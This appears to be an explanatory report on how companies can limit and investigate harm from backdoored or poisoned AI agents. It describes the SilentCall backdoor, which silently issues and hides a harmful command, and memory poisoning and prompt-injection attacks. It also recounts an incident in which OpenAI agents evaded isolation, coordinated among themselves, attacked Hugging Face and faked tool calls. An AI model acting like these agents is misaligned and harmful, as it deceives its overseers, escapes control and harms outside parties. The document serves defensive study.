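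Besides the clerk's time, the main problem is that the clerk may get used to approving drafts. With two wrong payments among 10,000 drafts, the clerk would see one about every six months, after thousands of correct ones. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to review each command at first, then switch to automatic approval once the agent has been right for long enough. They did not measure this, but the worry is reasonable. If Fernhill's clerk caught only 20% of wrong payments instead of 90%, checking the large invoices would save £640 a year but still cost £1,333.

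Fernhill could measure the clerk's attention by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts each month, with a block that prevents them from being paid. It could also ask for approval less often, so that each request gets more thought.

Even a careful reviewer can miss a harmful action if the screen doesn't show it. When SilentCall's trigger was present, the agent issued the harmful command alongside the one the user wanted in at least 95% of cases, and its reply at temperature zero never mentioned the harmful command. Summaries can also hide important details. For example, a clerk who sees only "pay Green Valley Seeds" can't check the account number. The reviewer therefore needs to see every tool call with its full details, and the software should carry out exactly what the reviewer approved.

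### An automatic check on each tool call

People can't review every command from a busy agent, so Pallakonda and colleagues built an automatic check for SilentCall. A small classifier examines each command before it runs and labels it safe, warning or critical. Critical commands go to a general-purpose language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the command.

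In a test on 10,007 commands, the check caught every instance of the payload and wrongly stopped 1.73% of legitimate commands. At that rate, it would wrongly stop about 1,730 of every 100,000 legitimate commands, compared with about 16,350 for the classifier alone. It delayed each command by about half a second on average. A smaller model in the second stage let through two payloads that the classifier had correctly flagged.

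Those false stops could bring back the problem of habit. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls in each of 10,000 runs, and two of those 100,000 calls are harmful. If the check performs as well as it did in the test, a person who reviewed every stop would see about 865 false alarms for each real one.

The perfect detection rate is also weak evidence that the check would catch other attacks. The test placed the same harmful command in different conversations, so the researchers measured only how consistently the check detected that command. Uploading passwords looks suspicious in almost any context, but a check could miss a refund to the wrong customer because it looks like any other refund. General-purpose guardrails did nothing to reduce the leaks from Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agents.

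### When the checker shares the fault

A second model can help only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of harmful actions would get past both, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, 10% still would.

The result could be worse if the checker is a copy of the poisoned agent, because it has to read the conversation to judge an action, and the conversation may contain the trigger. SilentCall's training also taught the poisoned models not to mention the extra command, which gives some reason for concern. Pallakonda and colleagues did not use their poisoned models as checkers, so it is unknown whether those models would also approve the command.

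Two models with different names may be copies of the same original. Volunteers often compress popular open models and republish them, and a fault in the original can survive in each version. If Fernhill used its base model with the French adapter as the agent, and the same model without the adapter as the checker, a backdoor in the base model could affect both. Choosing a checker from another developer reduces this risk, although models trained on similar web text can share mistakes, such as the invented package names in Churilov's study. A fixed rule, such as a check against the approved supplier list, involves no training data that could be poisoned.

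### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that some agents should be excluded from all of these calculations. They divide systems into five levels by how much the model controls. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the model decides | Example at Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the software does next | Summarises a complaint for staff |
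| Router | Which fixed path to follow | Sends a complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what values | Pays a refund of an amount it has chosen |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and when to stop | Handles a complaint from the first message to the refund |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes and runs a program that changes the order database |

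They object to the last level, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. At the other levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can block communication with outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code may find a route that nobody thought to block. The underlying model's errors and inconsistency can also build up more as people give up control, and people are more likely to trust a system's mistakes if it is usually right.

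Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People prevented a disaster by comparing separate warning systems. The researchers conclude that full autonomy for AI agents has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit.

Mitchell and colleagues also report that some supporters of full autonomy think it could help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error. Others expect that systems with human-level general ability would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over these systems.

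They reviewed research, surveys and product descriptions, and organised the review around 14 values such as privacy and accuracy. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their scale also describes how much the model decides but leaves out what its decisions can affect. For example, an agent that writes its own code on a sealed test machine may be less dangerous than one that makes a single tool call to a bank.

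The argument is especially strong for poisoned models, though. If an agent can write and run any code with full access to a company's systems, nobody can list what it could do, which is the first step of the procedure. The company would have to restrict what the code can reach, and the agent would no longer be fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense.

### Extending freedom gradually

Most alternatives to full autonomy add freedom in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with low-risk tasks, giving the agent more access and independence as people learn its limits, and withdrawing both after failures. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, likewise propose letting an organisation revoke the agent's authorisation at any time, based on the agent's behaviour, its surroundings and signs of risk.

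This approach lets a company benefit from an agent without trusting it fully from the start. It also produces evidence about ordinary faults. If Fernhill's payment agent drafts 5,000 invoices with very few mistakes, Fernhill has a good reason to let it send the small ones.

A good record is much weaker evidence against a backdoor. SilentCall behaved well until a preset date, so it could have earned more freedom at every stage and then misused all of it. Fernhill should therefore use the agent's record to decide how often people check for ordinary mistakes, but keep the limits on the largest possible loss. For example, after a good year the clerk could read fewer drafts, but Fernhill would keep the approved supplier list and the daily spending limit.

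### Official guidance and law

Most official texts on agents are voluntary. The six cyber agencies published their joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Read strictly, this advice would rule out Fernhill's payment agent and perhaps its support agent, which handles customers' personal details.

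The agencies refer readers to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, for help in listing possible attacks. OWASP released its top ten risks for agents on 9 December 2025.

NIST now calls AI "super intelligence", the term an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, dated 16 October 2026, mainly concern incidents during training and testing, but may also apply to companies that deploy highly capable agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's controls, when neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. The National Law Review points out that this excludes actions caused by a deliberately planted backdoor. A company that follows the practices should therefore cover poisoned models in its ordinary security plan.

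NIST's ten principles for agent identity followed on 27 October. According to Biometric Update, they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, with people involved when the stakes rise, but NIST accepts that current technology can't fully meet all of them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which NIST released as a draft on 9 November, sets out common terms for attacks, including data poisoning, and ways to reduce the harm. It concentrates on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December 2026 (NIST, 2026).

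Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law, in force since 27 July, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Fernhill's support and payment agents would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened its job applicants probably would.

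## Finding the cause after an agent has done harm

Limits on an agent can keep the damage small, but its operator still has to find the cause. Suppose Fernhill's support agent answers a routine question about a delivery and, in the same run, emails the customer's address and order history to a stranger. The agent may have a backdoor, or it may have followed an instruction hidden on a supplier's web page, acted on a false note in its own memory, or made a mistake. Fernhill needs to know which, because the fix depends on the cause. Retraining the model, for example, would leave a false note in place, and a backdoor would remain if Fernhill only deleted the note.

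### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

Some of the obvious ways to stop an agent also destroy the records, so the order of work matters.

1. Withdraw the agent's passwords, keys and tools. Do the same for every other copy. Pause whatever changes the agent, including automatic updates and training on recent conversations.
2. Save the exact model and any adapter, with their hashes. For a hosted model, save the provider's version name and ask the provider to keep that version available.
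3. Save the settings, including the temperature, the rule for discarding unlikely tokens, the agent's instructions and the version of the scaffold.
4. Save everything the model read during the run, including tool replies and page text that people cannot see.
5. Save the agent's memory, with deleted entries and the date and source of each one.
6. Collect records that the agent could not have changed, such as the mail server's log.
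7. Replay the run on an isolated machine with imitation tools, changing one thing at a time.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how a repair can erase evidence. Agents at OpenAI had gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages and were using it to leave messages for one another. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which wiped the messages. The investigators later saw only one transcript from before that date, and had to take OpenAI's word that they were not missing anything critical.

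Ordinary logs may also leave out what an agent retrieved from memory. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that look up stored facts by calling a tool. Successful attacks left a recognisable sequence in which the agent called this tool before sending an email. If a scaffold adds stored notes to the context automatically, there is no tool call to find, so the scaffold needs to log each retrieval.

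### Six possible causes

| Cause | Evidence that favours it | Comparison to run |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The act recurs with a particular phrase, date or file path, even with an empty memory, and an outsider could have planted examples that link the two | A model trained the same way without the suspect data |
| Faulty training data | The act fits an old policy or a known bad example, and similar ordinary cases go wrong too | The same, using many similar cases |
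| Prompt injection | A page, file or message from that run contains an instruction that matches the act | The same run without that text |
| Memory poisoning | A stored entry supports the act, and copies of the agent without the entry behave normally | The same run with the memory emptied |
| Ordinary error | The act has no consistent cue, and clean models also do it occasionally | A clean model on the same task |
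| Badly set task | The act follows from the instructions or the score, or the agent had no legitimate way to succeed | The same model with the task corrected |

More than one row can apply. In Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned recordings, for example, a prompt injection became training data. Fernhill should therefore remove each suspected cause and measure how much the rate of harm changes, instead of stopping at the first plausible one.

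### When the fault is in the agent's memory

A prompt injection normally affects only one run, because the next run starts without the misleading text. Its effect can last much longer if the agent keeps notes between runs. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by Forcepoint, a security company. A travel assistant's browser tool fetched a page that looked like a booking advisory but contained hidden text about a fake travel provider. The assistant stored the hidden text's content as a useful fact. When a user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended the fake provider.

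Microsoft (2026) found companies using links that open an AI assistant with a request already filled in. The requests are written to influence which sources the assistant remembers and recommends. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) report that Microsoft counted 31 such companies in 14 industries over 60 days.

An agent may do harm long after it stores a false entry in its memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, a document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to store a made-up fact about its user, which can stay dormant and affect several later conversations. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that by the time the agent acts, the chance to observe the poisoning has passed, so a check at only one of these points misses what happens at the other. An investigator may therefore need logs from months before the incident.

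A University of Calgary study examined the delay between attack and effect in 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. One of the researchers describes it in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. The attacks used chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering or slow drift. The researchers tracked each agent's behaviour over time instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded. Slow-drift and backdoor-trigger attacks could pass checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they took effect.

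To an observer, memory poisoning looks much like a trained backdoor. The agent works normally until a relevant request brings up the false entry, so the request acts as a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes memory poisoning as a way to create a backdoor after a model's release, with the dormant part stored in memory instead of the model's parameters. Emptying the memory should stop this kind of attack but would not affect a trained backdoor. As the technology site iXBT notes, the Calgary researchers constructed all the attacks they studied, so their results cannot show how common such attacks are.

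An investigator can easily blame the model for harm caused by a memory attack. Ahad and colleagues tested systems of three agents that shared a document store. They added documents to the store that were written to look like official policy. In their main example, the agents then put customers' identity numbers into reports for a company's board, against the company's real rules. The researchers gave 64 harmful cases to an existing method for finding the cause of agent failures, and it identified the model as the cause every time. A company that acted on this result would retrain the model but leave the document in place, and the leak would return.

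The researchers designed these documents to escape detection, so the error rate in ordinary investigations should be lower than 64 out of 64. They also prove that an agent with a poisoned memory and a model with a genuine fault can produce identical session logs. But the proof covers only audits of the model alone, and an investigator who has saved the agent's memory can test that memory directly. In 59 of 65 cases, the agents cited the planted document as their authority in their written reasoning, which would have been a strong clue for anyone who read that reasoning.

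To find the responsible entry, an investigator can neutralise one entry at a time and replay the run. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives the example of an airline-booking agent with one entry that looked suspicious and another that looked normal but directed payments to an attacker. Only neutralising the normal-looking entry stopped the harmful action. Ahad and colleagues' counterfactual test found the responsible entry with 87.5% accuracy and no false alarms, while a method that examined the entries' content found none. *MemAudit* (2026) combines tests of entries' effects with a search for unusual entries.

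Removing one entry at a time takes at least one replay per entry, and many more if the harm is intermittent. Fernhill could save work by removing half the entries at a time, though that may mislead it if two entries cause harm only together.

Evidence that memory changed an agent's behaviour does not prove that anyone attacked the agent. Ahad and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which agents became less safe as they accumulated ordinary notes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) isolates this effect by giving agents the same test requests with different amounts of memory. If Fernhill keeps dated copies of its agent's memory, it can test the agent with each copy in the same way to see whether the behaviour changed suddenly or gradually.

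### Why one failed replay proves little

Fernhill's engineers notice an odd product description in the customer's message. The same phrase appears in 60 of the public training examples with no known author. The engineers replay the run once with the phrase in place, and the agent behaves normally.

One clean replay is only weak evidence that the phrase cannot cause the leak. Suppose the engineers initially think there is a 50% chance that it can, and that if it can, it does so in 4.5% of runs. If the phrase can cause the leak, a single replay would still be clean 95.5% of the time, so one clean replay should lower their estimate only from 50% to 48.8%. They would need 64 clean replays to lower it to about 5%.

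More reliable attacks can fail in a replay too. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), planted memories produced the attacker's intended result about 60% of the time on average, so about 40% of single replays would not reproduce it. The replay may also differ from the original run. For example, if the engineers let the scaffold insert today's date instead of the original date, they could miss a date trigger like SilentCall's.

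They therefore replay the recorded run 200 times with the phrase and 200 times with an ordinary product description of about the same length. The agent leaks data in none of the runs without the phrase and in nine of the runs with it, a rate of 4.5% (95% Wilson interval 2.4% to 8.3%).

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this uneven if the phrase made no difference. In that case, the nine leaks could have fallen anywhere among the 400 runs. The chance that all nine would fall in the 200 runs with the phrase is:

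(200/400) × (199/399) × … × (192/392) ≈ 0.0018

This is about 1 in 560. Each fraction is slightly smaller than the last because every leak uses up one of the 200 places. The test is one-sided, so it counts only results in the direction the engineers suspected. If they had tried 20 phrases and reported only the best one, the chance of a result this convincing by luck could be as high as 3.5%, and they would need to repeat the test on fresh runs.

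The result shows that the phrase matters in this run, but not why. The phrase could confuse any model, or it could cause the agent to retrieve a false entry from memory. To find out, the engineers empty the memory, keep the phrase and run another 200 replays. They also need a clean model, trained the same way but without the 60 suspect examples. The table lists three possible results.

| Leaks from the deployed model | Leaks from the clean model | Most likely explanation |
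|---|---|---|
| 9 in 200 | 0 in 200 | The suspect examples contributed to the leak |
| 9 in 200 | 8 in 200 | The phrase misleads both models, so the leak does not depend on those examples |
| 0 in 200 | Not tested | The leak depended on something in memory |

An earlier saved version of the model is easier to obtain than a clean one and can be used instead, but it may differ from the current model in other ways. For example, if Fernhill added the vendor's conversations at the same time as the public examples, either could have caused the harm.

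Chance in training also complicates the comparison. As with SilentCall, the same data can produce a strong fault in one model and a weak one in another, so a single model trained without the suspect examples might lack the fault by luck. Fernhill should train several models with the examples and several without. If all five models trained with them leak and none of the five trained without them do, the chance of that split by luck is 1 in 252. With three of each, it is 1 in 20.

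### Tracing the behaviour to training examples

The engineers suspected the 60 examples because the phrase appeared in them. Without such a clue, they can test saved versions of the model to find the training stage after which the leak first appears. The poison may have entered at an earlier stage. Hu and colleagues planted theirs in pretraining, but the payload seldom appeared until after clean fine-tuning.

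They can then search that stage and the earlier ones for the stranger's address and for any action that sends data out. This takes little effort and will find crude poison, but it fails when the examples share no words with the harmful action. For example, no text search would have connected lists of numbers with a model's preference for owls.

An influence estimate ranks examples by their effect instead of their wording. It approximates how the model's behaviour would have changed if training had given one example slightly more weight:

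influence of z on q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the harmful action in its context, and L measures how badly the model predicts each of them. ∇L gives the rate at which that error changes with each parameter, and H describes how the total training error curves around the model's final parameters. A large positive result means giving z more weight in training would have made the harmful action more likely.

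For a model with 4 billion parameters, H would have 16 billion billion entries, so practical methods use rough approximations. The formula also describes a small change in the weight of one example, while an attack may depend on thousands of examples together. Removing any one of Hu and colleagues' 500,000 documents would probably have changed almost nothing. Clean examples can also help cause the behaviour. The student in Clarke and colleagues' experiment answered in German only after training on both the poisoned and the clean lists, so a correct ranking might include both.

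In the poisoning experiments described earlier, the researchers knew which examples they had planted, so their results show how poison can lead to harm but not whether an investigator could trace harm back to the poison. A high influence score for a training example is best treated as a reason to retrain the model without that example and measure how its behaviour changes.

Even then, Fernhill would need records of where the examples came from to judge whether anyone had intended harm. It would have good reason to suspect poisoning if one new account had uploaded all 60 in an afternoon. An accident would be more likely if they came from many long-standing contributors who had copied the same faulty template. Fernhill could do none of this for the web text behind its base model, because it has no copy to search.

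### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for the AI evaluation organisation METR, investigated the agents' behaviour. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. These records suggested that a badly set task, rather than poisoned data, had caused the behaviour.

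OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into this way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages.

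Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags and could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this imagined check worked.

The timing fits this explanation, since participation in the attack among agents using the message board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. An agent that had organised much of the cheating research hoped the site was connected to its target program, and seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. Messages from other agents steered many of the runs, much as a prompt injection would, though no outside attacker wrote them. Some agents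 called themselves "poisoned", but they meant that they had already seen a flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them.

The investigation did not rule out a fault in the training data. An impossible task explains why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not why they were willing to attack another company even though they recognised that this was outside their task. The agreed scope excluded how this behaviour arose in training. One researcher told the team that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from the board. A badly chosen reward could also have contributed, since OpenAI's earlier experiment with two graders showed that a model can learn to cheat when its grader is lax.

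The team could not test these ideas by replaying runs because about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Investigators therefore need both an exact copy of a model and a safe way to run it.

The agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though all the fakes the team found were small tests. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, to read the material. Wijk and colleagues say the model made errors, and they cannot rule out that it misled them.

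### Why confirmed cases would be hard to find

None of the studies and incident reports discussed so far traces real harm by a deployed agent to poisoned training data. Researchers created the poisoned agents in their experiments. The evidence from outside the laboratory, such as Poison Fountain's output in a public web archive, shows only attempts to poison training data.

A lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no such harm has occurred. To confirm a case, someone would have to notice the harm, keep the exact model, rule out other causes, get access to the training data, show that the data caused the harm and publish the result. A company using a hosted model usually cannot get further than ruling out other causes. The provider could go further, but might not want to publish what it found.

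Suppose poisoned data had caused harm in 20 deployed agents, and each case had a 5% chance of passing every stage and becoming public. The chance that none would become public would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 200 cases, it would be less than 1 in 20,000. Under these invented assumptions, the absence of public cases would be strong evidence against widespread harm but weak evidence against a few well-hidden attacks.

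More systematic investigation would raise that 5% and make an absence of reports more informative. In July 2026, METR urged AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour and investigate how the most serious ones arose from training and deployment. According to The Decoder, METR would ideally like independent researchers to do the investigating.
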